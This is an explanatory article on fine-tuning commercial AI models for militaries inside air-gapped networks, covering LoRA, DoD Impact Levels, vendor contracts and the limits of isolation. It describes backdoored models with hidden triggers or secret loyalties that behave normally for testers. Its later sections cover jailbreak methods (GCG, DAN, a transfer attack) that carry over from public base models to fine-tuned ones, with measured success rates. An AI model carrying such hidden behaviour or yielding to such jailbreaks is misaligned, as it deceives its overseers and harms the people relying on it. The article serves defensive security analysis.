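# Air-gapped fine-tuning of commercial AI models on military data: what isolation protects and what it leaves exposed

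## What does it mean to fine-tune a commercial model behind an air gap?

Air-gapped fine-tuning means moving a company's general-purpose AI model onto a network with no internet connection and training it further there on data that must not leave that network. Armed forces are interested in this because private companies now build the most capable models, while much of the data that would fit those models to military work is secret. That data may not be sent to the company's own data centres, so the model has to be moved to where the data is held.

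Most of the models in question are large language models, programs that take in text and continue it one small piece (a "token") at a time. The company delivers mainly a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. A training program sets these numbers automatically, adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output scores well. An engineer therefore cannot learn everything the model will do by reading the file, as one might with ordinary source code.

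### From public text to a classified network

The developer first pretrains the model. The training program gives the model a vast body of text, much of it from the public web, and has it predict each next token. Where the prediction is poor, the program adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. The model gets most of its command of language and facts from this stage. The developer then trains it further on example conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks that a computer can grade, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. The resulting general-purpose model is the base model from which a defence user starts.

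Next, the model has to be brought inside the air gap. In May 2025 OpenAI's representative arrived with an armed escort at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, carrying locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The weights were to be installed on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Joshua Keating, who visited in January 2026, described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Venado was running o3 on a classified network by late August 2025 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists at Los Alamos and two sister laboratories type questions to it from their desks, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Keating wrote that the laboratory's computers form a closed system, but that the OpenAI software "brings with it learning it has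 acquired" since the company began developing it.

Some users only run the finished model in isolation. Others want to train it further. Brandon Stackpole, who manages a US Army programme for classified connectivity, described how this might work in *Building a Specialized GPT*, an opinion piece on the website of AFCEA, a military communications association. The model would first train on unclassified military text to learn the vocabulary and the format of a brief. It would then move into an enclave, an isolated environment with controlled access, and train on curated libraries of classified documents. Next, cleared analysts would correct and rank its answers, and another round of training would adjust its weights to favour the answers they prefer. For as long as the model is in use, cleared staff would question it and check its answers.

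The sketch is reasonable. The procedure starts from a general model such as GPT-5 and adds the classified library to its training, but no step removes what the model learned earlier. Stackpole's conclusion that the model "only knows what we want it to know" because the training data is curated therefore does not follow.

### Reading classified text and learning from it

Much work with secret documents involves no training. An analyst can paste a report into the prompt, or a search system can find relevant documents and add them automatically, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model computes its answer from that text and its weights, without changing the weights. When the session closes, no trace of the report remains in the model, although the server may well keep a log. Fine-tuning on the same report does change the weights, and some trace of the report can then remain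 in the model for every later user. As of March 2026, commercial models on US classified networks could read secret data but had not been trained on it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, and the Pentagon was discussing plans to change that.

Access control is much harder with fine-tuning than with retrieval. A retrieval system can check a user's clearance before it fetches a document, and deleting the document keeps it out of later answers. Administrators can't restrict or delete a single report as cleanly once a model has been trained on it.

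The difference matters much less for a fault that came with the base model, since both cases use the supplier's weights. Stackpole's design includes retrieval as well as training, and would require the model to find and cite the relevant documents before answering, instead of answering from memory. That is a sensible check on invented facts, but the weights still determine which passages the model picks out, how it summarises them and what it leaves out.

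### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Full fine-tuning continues the developer's training with new examples. Suppose each example pairs a request x with a good answer y. The training program adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability that the model assigns to y given x, summed over every token of every answer. Any weight may change, and the result is a second model as large as the first. One copy of GPT-3 takes 350 gigabytes, so separate versions for a hundred tasks would need about 35 terabytes (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*).

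Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the base model and trains a small addition to it, an adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another as text passes through the model. Call one such matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices (times a constant that sets the scale):

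W′ = W + BA

If W is a d-by-k matrix, then B is d-by-r and A is r-by-k, where the rank r is a small number that the engineer picks. The product BA is d-by-k, so it can be added to W, but training only has to find the entries of B and A. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds 16,777,216 numbers, all frozen. At rank 16, B and A hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, so for this matrix the military user trains about 0.8% as many numbers as the supplier provided. Hu and colleagues trained an even smaller share on GPT-3, using rank 4 and putting adapters on only some of the matrices. The file holding the trained result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In an enclave with a fixed stock of processors,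 reductions of that size can make the difference between being able to train and not. Small adapters also let several offices share one base model and swap adapters according to the task. Newer methods such as *BaLoRA* (2026) build on the same construction.

The W in the formula comes from the supplier, and training inside the enclave does not change it. Before deployment, engineers often add BA to W and store only the sum. The deployed file then differs from the one the supplier delivered, but subtracting BA recovers W.

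The size of A also limits what an adapter can do. A has 16 rows, so it can respond to at most 16 independent directions in a space of 4,096. Along at least 4,080 others, the product Ax is zero and W′x equals Wx exactly. Training may still remove an unwanted behaviour, because real inputs mix many directions and each of the model's many layers alters what the next one receives. Full fine-tuning isn't limited to 16 directions, though it also starts from the supplier's weights. Only experiments can show whether a given round of training removes a given fault.

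### The gap and the ways across it

An air gap physically separates a computer or network from all less trusted networks, with no cable between them and no working wireless card. Synac's glossary entry *air gap* adds the condition that data crosses only by hand and under human control, as when somebody carries a disk across a room.

Models, software updates and new documents still have to enter an air-gapped network, and finished reports have to leave it. The oldest route is removable media such as a USB drive, and the Los Alamos briefcases were a heavily guarded example. A data diode is a hardware link that can carry data in only one direction. Between networks of different classification, agencies also install filters known as guards or cross-domain solutions, which check each transfer against fixed rules and may hold it for a human reviewer. Diodes and guards can move data automatically,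 so a network that relies on them doesn't meet the glossary's stricter definition, even if its operators call it air-gapped. Commercial usage is looser still. IBM's *What is an air gap?* includes "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones, but acknowledges that they are less secure.

Checks on data crossing an air gap depend on its direction. Operators call the side with less sensitive data the low side and the other the high side. Where the aim is to protect secrets, data may move up with fairly light checks, but moving it down typically requires approval from several people. Some industrial plants do the reverse because they worry more about a bad command coming in than a reading going out. A commercial model's weights move from the low side to the high side. Security staff can screen the files for malicious software, but even a thorough virus scan can't detect a harmful behaviour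 the model learned in training, because that behaviour exists only as a pattern in billions of numbers, with no known signature for the scanner to match.

### Impact Levels, and clouds that only look isolated

US military systems vary considerably in how isolated they are from the outside. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the information a service may hold and the harm a security failure would cause. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out four levels. The numbering has gaps because DISA dropped levels 1 and 3, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported.

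| Impact Level | Information it may hold | Usual route for military users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and low-sensitivity unclassified data | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information; unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet |

NIPRNet is the Defense Department's unclassified network, whose users reach the internet through official access points. SIPRNet is the separate network for Secret material. A company that hosts a level 6 service must run it on infrastructure dedicated entirely to that service and separate from the company's other systems, although DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product. The guide covers material only up to Secret. Top Secret material travels on other networks, chiefly the Joint Worldwide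 Intelligence Communications System (JWICS). Announcements about military AI also mention an "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

A service can therefore have official approval for sensitive military data without having an air gap. Breaking Defense describes GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon offers commercial models to its workforce, as secure but unclassified. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* covers ordinary Google Cloud products up to level 5. These services are access-controlled clouds, which run on networks connected to the internet and rely on logins, encryption and monitoring to keep unauthorized people out. In a press release about military AI, "secure" may mean either air-gapped or access-controlled,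 but claims about what an air gap prevents apply only to systems that have one.

### Who can reach the model, and what the model already was

The three traditional aims of information security are confidentiality, availability and integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies them to AI. Confidentiality means keeping the weights, the training data, and users' inputs and the model's outputs secret. Availability means reliable service with little downtime. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the machines that train and run the model, at any point in development or use.

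DISA uses the same vocabulary, and its security controls for levels 5 and 6 assume a high need for both confidentiality and integrity. But its definition of the levels applies those words to the information inside a cloud service, not to how a supplier trained a model, perhaps a year before anyone installed it there.

The most common worry about that earlier period is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by some input or circumstance, called the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model that produces insecure code when it meets a particular phrase. It otherwise behaves normally, so a tester who never uses the phrase sees nothing wrong. They also describe secret loyalties, which are undisclosed dispositions to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. The most sophisticated form of these needs no trigger. An outsider might plant a backdoor or secret loyalty by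 slipping examples into the training data, and an insider at the developer would have more direct means.

An inherited compromise is any harmful behaviour or weakness that was in the model before the defence user received it. The term covers backdoors, secret loyalties and accidents, such as a bias from unbalanced data or an unwanted behaviour that the developer mistakenly rewarded during training.

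Isolation controls who can reach the model after it arrives, but it does not address a compromise the model already carried. At Los Alamos, the locked cases and armed escort made the weights hard to steal or swap in transit, and the closed network now makes them hard for outsiders to reach. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that the file a laboratory installs is the one the supplier sent. None of these measures would reveal a backdoor that neither the supplier nor the laboratory knew about.

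## How do armed forces adapt general-purpose models today?

Adaptation methods differ in how much they change the supplied model. The lightest leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts instructions and documents in its input. Vendors also train special government versions before delivery. Some users fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or hire a contractor to do it. The Pentagon has also been planning to train leading companies' models on classified data.

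The method largely settles who is in a position to look inside the model for a fault.

| Method | What changes | Who holds the weights | Who trains | What the buyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and retrieval | The text the model reads | Usually the vendor or its cloud host | Nobody, after delivery | Its own documents, the prompts and the answers |
| Government version | The weights, before delivery | Usually the vendor or its cloud host | The vendor | The answers, plus whatever the contract opens up |
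| Fine-tuned open-weight model | The weights, or an adapter | The military user or a contractor | The military user or a contractor | All the weights and its own training data, but often not the supplier's |
| Training on classified data (planned) | The weights, inside an enclave | An accredited data centre | The company or the government; accounts differ | The classified training data; access to the weights is unclear |

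Real systems mix these methods. A vendor's government version often sits behind a retrieval system, and a fine-tuned open-weight model still needs instructions.

### Instructions, documents and search

The easiest adaptation is a standing instruction, which is text that the software adds before every question. One such instruction might be to follow a service's format for travel requests and leave a field blank when the traveller has not supplied the information. Staff can set up tools with such instructions themselves on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. OpenAI's product there, ChatGPT Mil, includes "custom GPTs", which are chatbots with saved instructions and files. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that employees can use them for repeatable jobs such as filling out travel forms.

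Retrieval adds a library. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to it and pastes them into the prompt. One common measure of closeness treats the two lists, q and p, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

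similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library of classified reports that the analyst is cleared to read, and a commercial model on secure servers writes an answer from the results. The system can't answer a question about Chinese military technology, because the library has no reports on that subject and the model never trained on any. Operators often set these systems to erase the questions and answers when the session ends.

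Several small companies supply the software around the model. Unstructured converts messy files, including unusual classified formats, into a form a search system can use. Arize AI tests and monitors the finished systems. Ask Sage sells the interface where users type their questions, and German counted 14,000 teams in 27 US government agencies among its subscribers. A classified question may therefore pass through several firms' software on its way to the model and back, and the buyer has to trust all of it.

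The buyer can inspect much of this setup, because it chose the documents and can log every passage the system fetches and every answer the model gives. But the vendor or a cloud company usually holds the model's weights. Anthropic's Claude, for example, reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir, a defence software company, ran the platform and Amazon Web Services ran the cloud underneath it.

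GenAI.mil is the most widely used example of this light kind of adaptation. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, for a potential audience of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. More than a million people had signed on by April 2026. ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, and all three models are approved at Impact Level 5, the highest level for unclassified data. OpenAI's product received that approval after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Its data stays inside its own environment and is not used to train OpenAI's models, Fortune (2026) reported.

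The GenAI.mil portal is still fairly basic. A US official said in September 2026 that a job that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The official could not connect other software to the portal, use it inside an email inbox or build agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a series of actions. The department was evidently working on agents, since its staff had taught sailors in Hawaii to build them that July.

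### Government versions trained by the vendor

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, in June 2025, when agencies were already using them. The company said the models refused less often when given classified material and better understood intelligence and defence documents. In February 2026 Claude was still the only model available on the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI and xAI then signed contracts for classified use, but their models were not ready at first, as thezvi's blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts* noted. OpenAI's o3 was by then running on a classified network at Los Alamos, but that laboratory belongs to the Energy Department.

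The vendor of a government version changes the model before the buyer sees it. The buyer can test the model with its own questions to measure accuracy or refusals, but it can't read the training examples or compare the weights with the public model's unless the contract provides for it.

It is often hard to tell how much training a government version of a model has had. Pentagon officials described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", which could mean newly trained weights or the public weights with different instructions, filters and hosting. A buyer needs to find out which to know what it has inherited.

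OpenAI published some terms of its deal for classified networks in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. The company supplies the model only through a cloud and runs the "safety stack" itself, including classifiers, which are separate programs that check how people use the model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company said it would not provide models without safety training or put its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone or a soldier's laptop.

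OpenAI presents these terms as a way to enforce its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They also affect the inherited risk. Engineers who know the model well stay involved and may notice odd behaviour that a military operator would miss. But the supplier keeps sending updates into the classified system, so the buyer has to trust each update as well as the original delivery.

The Intercept, a US news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained over 400 pages of records on the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and that the contracts provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models".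 The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. A vendor can use such material to steer its own training towards military work without including any classified documents in the training data.

An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside military units, including the regional combatant commands. The government completely blacked out its "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the absence doesn't prove much.

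The most disputed passage concerns refusals. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Biddle reported that contract version P00003 called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted P00003. OpenAI replied that the released text was an earlier Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the wording. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon said the final contract doesn't contain the clause. But The Intercept had requested only executed contracts, and no document it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the signed version contained the clause, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

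It remains unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause. There is stronger evidence that the Pentagon asked for it, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed the language. The request may have an ordinary motive, since a model trained for the public may refuse to answer a bomb disposal technician's question about explosives.

A vendor can reduce a model's refusals by changing the instructions and filters around it, or by training it on examples in which it complies. If a retrained model refuses 5 of 1,000 routine military requests, down from 80, the buyer has good evidence that refusals fell but cannot tell from the count what else the retraining changed.

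### Open-weight models, and cases built differently

The buyer of an open-weight model can download the weights, carry them into the enclave and train an adapter or the whole model there itself. It can inspect every weight before and after training. It can also keep one version unchanged for as long as it likes, which a customer of a vendor-run cloud may not be able to do.

Access of this kind depends on the supplier's licence, at least for users who respect it. Meta at first barred military use of its Llama models, then reversed course in late 2024 (Fortune, 2024). That November, the contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy. Scale offered it only inside controlled government systems. Outside researchers could at least study the base model, because Meta had published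 Llama 3's weights, but they can't do the same with Claude Gov.

Much of a contractor's work is preparing data. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* relays an example that Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a former Marine, gave Defense One. Military records showed that an aircraft had changed route, but the reason was in a chat system and nobody had collected it. A model trained on such records would learn that planes get diverted but not why, so people first have to find the missing context and label the data.

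Tadross also gave a practical argument for small models that run on a laptop. An enemy with strong electronic warfare may jam the radio link to a distant data centre, leaving a planner near the front without a model. OpenAI's published terms for classified use rule out field hardware, so a unit that wants a local model has to look elsewhere, most obviously to models with open weights.

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks included Nvidia, the chipmaker, and Reflection AI, a start-up. TechSpot interpreted the choice as a push towards models whose inner workings the buyer can inspect and modify. Nvidia's open Nemotron models are also available to US agencies through Palantir. In *Open Models, Closed Environments*, Nvidia argues that independent researchers can find weaknesses and biases in an open model that its maker missed. The argument is sound, but it comes from a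 supplier of open models and depends on somebody doing the review. Even with access to the weights, reviewers may understand little of how the model works.

An "open" supplier can win government business before it has released an open model to review. Reflection had a Pentagon deal and was due to supply the Energy Department with models that the department could customise with its own data. In late May 2026, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), it had yet to release a public open-weight model at the frontier, the level of the most capable systems, but planned to do so later in the year.

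Researchers in China have adapted an American model without its developer's permission. In a June 2024 paper, researchers including some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military question-answering model they had built on Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical means of stopping the researchers once the weights were public. They also inherited whatever Meta's training had put into the model. Chinese military procurement notices from 2025 name DeepSeek, a domestic family of open-weight models whose use removes the dependence on a foreign developer.

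France has also chosen a domestic supplier. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that releases the weights of many of its models. The ministry's AI agency oversees the work, and the models are to run on infrastructure under French control. A foreign government would find it harder to cut off or pressure a domestic supplier. But a French company can also train on poisoned web data or employ a disloyal engineer, so the ministry still has to check the model.

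### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review revealed a Pentagon plan to train commercial language models on classified material, citing a US defence official. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, where operators would pair a copy of a company's model with the data. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Earlier contracts had covered only training older computer vision models, which analyse images, and training on data that anyone could buy.

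Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* pointed out that training on military data might help a model answer better about situations that resemble past events the public never heard of. Retrieval can supply a report about one such event, but training can teach a model patterns that run through thousands of reports. But fine-tuning also weakens access control, which creates a dilemma. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German.

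It's unclear who would do the training. The Decoder describes AI companies training their models in the secure centres, while Engadget describes the Pentagon training copies of them. If the companies do it, their engineers would have to work largely without seeing the data, which makes failed training runs hard to diagnose. If the Pentagon does it, its staff would need working access to some of the most closely guarded weights in the industry. Neither outlet reports who would own the trained model, which matters at least as much as who owns the data. An owner with the right to examine the weights could search them for an inherited compromise, while a customer without that right could only prompt the model and read its answers.

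The Pentagon planned to try the models on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite imagery. This trial can show whether the equipment works and whether accuracy improves, but it would be a poor test for a backdoor, because the trigger is unlikely to appear in the data by chance.

It is not publicly known whether training on classified data has since begun. Brandon Stackpole's article for AFCEA describes fine-tuning for classified work as already "happening quietly" in air-gapped laboratories, but it names no model, laboratory or result. The Intercept's records don't answer the question either, because the government blacked out the descriptions of work added to the contracts after July 2025. Public information may also be getting scarcer. The Pentagon's AI office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in late 2026 and redesigned its website. *Questions about DOD’s frontier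 AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts then urged the office to share more with the public, as its predecessor had done.

Suitable hardware exists if the plan goes ahead. Google's 2025 contract included an air-gapped version of its cloud approved for Secret data, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*. Both the vendor's cloud and its model then sit inside the air gap.

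### From one supplier to several

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude ended because of a contract dispute unrelated to the model's training. Anthropic wanted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused and in early 2026 declared the company a supply-chain risk. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. The Associated Press article *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which supplies Grok; DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight.

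Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10. All the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence together for commanders, had moved months earlier. Michael expected to finish by the end of September. Vincent also reported that Michael thought relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the lead among AI companies changes from month to month. Michael added that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending the department's decision at the time and offered no measurements.

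Having several suppliers protects the military if one of them falls behind, withdraws or loses its approval. It doesn't make any one model sounder, and each new base model comes with its own training history. Switching is harder the more deeply a user has adapted the old model. The military can keep a retrieval library largely intact, since the next model can read the same documents. It can't carry over an adapter in the same way, because engineers trained the adapter's matrices, B and A, to correct one particular weight matrix, W, and another company's model has different matrices, often of different sizes. The military would have to run the training again on the new base model and repeat its tests.

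## Which attacks does isolation stop, and where does it fail on its own terms?

Militaries protect the model with much the same defences whichever supplier they pick. The air gap removes the network path to the outside world, access control restricts who inside may use the model, and limits on probing keep outsiders from sending it thousands of chosen inputs. Most attacks take several steps, so a defence can stop them by blocking just one.

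### Theft, tampering and remote commands

To steal a model remotely, an intruder must reach a machine that can read the weights and then send the file out. An air gap prevents both because no network connects the machine to the intruder. Connected military clouds are more exposed. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, relayed a Reuters report that attackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's flagship cloud.

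The air gap protects only the copy of the model inside it. A vendor usually keeps the same base model, or a closely related one, on its own internet-connected servers, so a thief who wants the base model can try to steal it there instead. Only the enclave holds what the military added: the adapter or retrained weights, the classified documents, and the users' questions and answers.

To tamper with a model remotely, an attacker needs a way to write to the machine, for instance to swap the weights file or change the model's standing instructions. The air gap blocks that too, but it doesn't help if somebody altered the weights file, or a later update, before it crossed the gap.

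Spyware usually contacts its operators for instructions and sends back what it has found. On an isolated network it can do neither, so the operators must decide in advance what it will do, and they can't correct it if the network differs from what they expected. This hinders spying more than sabotage, since a saboteur doesn't need anything sent back. A hidden trigger in a model would also have to work without instructions from an operator.

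### Misuse by people inside

Access control stops unauthorized people from opening a session or reading a file. The system checks each person's identity, whether their clearance covers the material and whether their job requires access to it. A clerk who fails any of these checks can't query the model, even from inside the right building.

The checks depend on the staff who maintain them. In December 2025 Japan's defence ministry published a list of its own lapses in handling specially protected secrets (防衛省, 2025). In two cases the army assigned people whose security assessments had expired, and they then handled secrets. Somebody in the air force emailed secret material to the wrong person, the intelligence headquarters put secrets on a computer system that wasn't approved for them, and a member of the navy kept secret material at home. The ministry disciplined 19 people and found no leak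 to outsiders.

Access control also can't stop a person who passes every check and then abuses their access. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst with a clearance, copied hundreds of thousands of files from SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, and gave them to WikiLeaks. Someone in that position could take a model the same way. The 35-megabyte adapter that Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3 would fit on any memory card, and the full 350-gigabyte model would fit on a higher-capacity card of the same physical size.

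### Attacks that work through questions and answers

An attacker can also learn a lot about a model without touching the weights file. The attacker can copy a model by sending it many questions and training another model to imitate its answers. Sometimes the answers reveal weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete weight matrix from each of two older OpenAI models through the company's public interface, for less than $20. The attacker can also extract training data by sending prompts that may draw out memorised text and searching the replies for it, or find inputs that fool the model by trying one and using the reply to adjust the next.

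Each of these attacks requires replies from the model, usually many of them. An outsider can't query an air-gapped model or read its answers, and so can't begin the attack. A cleared user can still try, although logs and query limits make a long campaign easier to notice.

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks by the access they require. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can calculate which changes to an input bring the model closer to complying. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the answers, and some methods use a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. With what the paper calls no-box access, the attacker gets no responses and has to prepare an input in advance. An air gap leaves outsiders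 with no-box access to the deployed model. How much this protects the model depends on which other models they can use to develop their attacks.

### Practising on the public copy

If the military has fine-tuned an open-weight model, anyone can download the same base model and attack it for as long as they like, with full access to the weights. Fine-tuning leaves much of the base model's inner workings in place, so an adversarial input that works on the public model may also work on the isolated one.

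There are reasons to doubt that it will. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that a prompt carries over between models when it exploits patterns in the data that most developers train on. A prompt tuned to one model's quirks generally fails on others. The paper puts most attacks in the second group, including GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a widely used white-box method that searches for text to add to a request so that the model complies.

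But a fine-tuned model may well keep its base model's quirks, and Tan and colleagues tested this. They took eight open-weight chat models of roughly 7 to 13 billion weights, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, and fine-tuned each one on five public datasets of general instructions, computer code and school mathematics. They used the base models to prepare attack prompts for 100 harmful requests, then tried the prompts on the 40 fine-tuned versions. They assumed an attacker who knew which base model the target came from but could not query the target or see its training data. A prompt counted as a success only if it worked on both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

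| Attack | What the attacker has | Success on the fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, run directly on the target | The fine-tuned weights | 29.6–70.2% |
| GCG, carried over | The public base model | 9.4–39.6% |
| Tan and colleagues' own method | The public base model and other fine-tuned copies of it | 62.6–89.0% |
| DAN, a ready-made role-playing prompt | Neither model | 0–9.0% |

Each range runs from the most resistant of the eight base models to the least, with results averaged over the five fine-tuned versions.

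GCG's success rate fell by roughly half to two-thirds when the researchers carried the attack over to fine-tuned models. Some other methods did worse. PIF never worked on any fine-tuned Llama model, and L4A, which the researchers adapted from attacks on image classifiers, succeeded 1.8–11.0% of the time. In another comparison, they prepared GCG prompts on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and a related model. The prompts succeeded 40.2% of the time on fine-tuned versions of that Llama 2, but only 0.6% of the time on fine-tuned versions of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

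The new method did much better because it uses activity inside the base model to predict which prompts are likely to still work after fine-tuning, and favours those. LoRA adapters gave no protection. On models trained on one of the instruction datasets, the method succeeded 66–85% of the time against adapters and 62–83% against ordinary fine-tuning. Further training on human preferences only reduced the success rate to 54–76%.

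The attack can work even if the attacker misidentifies the base model. Prompts prepared on the wrong model often still worked more than 60% of the time, though usually less often than prompts prepared on the right one. Those prepared on the larger Llama 2 averaged only about 37%. These rates are still high for prompts transferred between different companies' models, and they suggest that a good enough search can find weaknesses many models share.

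The attacker's practice copies resembled the targets because both came from the same small set of datasets, which may have made the attack easier. The results on the mathematics versions partly address this concern. None of the other four datasets was about mathematics, yet on the smaller Llama 2 the attack worked on the mathematics version 69% of the time, as often as on one of the instruction versions. Classified military reports could still differ more from public data than school mathematics does. The models were also small, and none was fine-tuned for military use.

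An enemy may gain more from a passage in a document that makes the model leave out or distort the rest of the text than from a jailbreak, especially if the army has asked its supplier for fewer refusals. Tan and colleagues did not test whether inputs of this kind carry over.

An outsider can't download the base weights of a closed model such as Claude, but can query the public version and practice attacks by trial and error, which is slower than working with the weights. An attacker who stole the weights from the vendor would be in the same position as with an open model.

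Tan and colleagues also propose a defence that would suit an enclave. Before fine-tuning, the user secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's weights in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. In tests on four base models, this cut the attack's success rate to between 18.2% and 31.2%, while none of the existing defences they tried got it below 47.4%. The size of the drop is surprising because, until it is fine-tuned, the rearranged model responds to every prompt exactly as the public one does, including attack prompts. The defence can therefore only work by changing how fine-tuning proceeds. Somebody should repeat the experiment before an army relies on the defence.

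### How things get across the gap

A prepared input still has to reach the model. For an intelligence system this may not be hard, because analysts feed it foreign news, intercepted messages and captured documents, some of which the adversary wrote. The text arrives by an approved route and contains nothing a virus scanner would detect.

Malicious software has crossed air gaps by cruder means. Stuxnet, a computer worm that a security company discovered in June 2010, had reached isolated machines at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, most likely on a USB drive. It searched for a specific arrangement of industrial controllers, changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the operators normal readings. Its creators had built the whole attack into the code, so they did not need to send it commands.

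In 2008 the Agent.BTZ worm infected US military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later said the infection began with a flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East. *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026) traces it to drives from a nearby kiosk. The clean-up took about 14 months, and the Pentagon banned USB drives for part of that time.

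Japan's army had a similar problem more recently, though the accounts conflict. In June 2026 the newspaper Nikkei reported from leaked documents that soldiers had used counterfeit, infected USB drives on computers connected to sensitive networks for nearly a year, as Cluley (2026) recounted in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*. The drives arrived in March 2024 during earthquake relief. *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (BenLurkin, 2026), a repost of Newsweek's summary, adds from Nikkei that six of the eight drives carried the malware, and that of the more than 50 computers that had connected to one, nearly half handled classified data. According to CyberInsider, some of the computers served classified command and control. The army discovered the malware in February 2025, after somebody noticed a slow computer.

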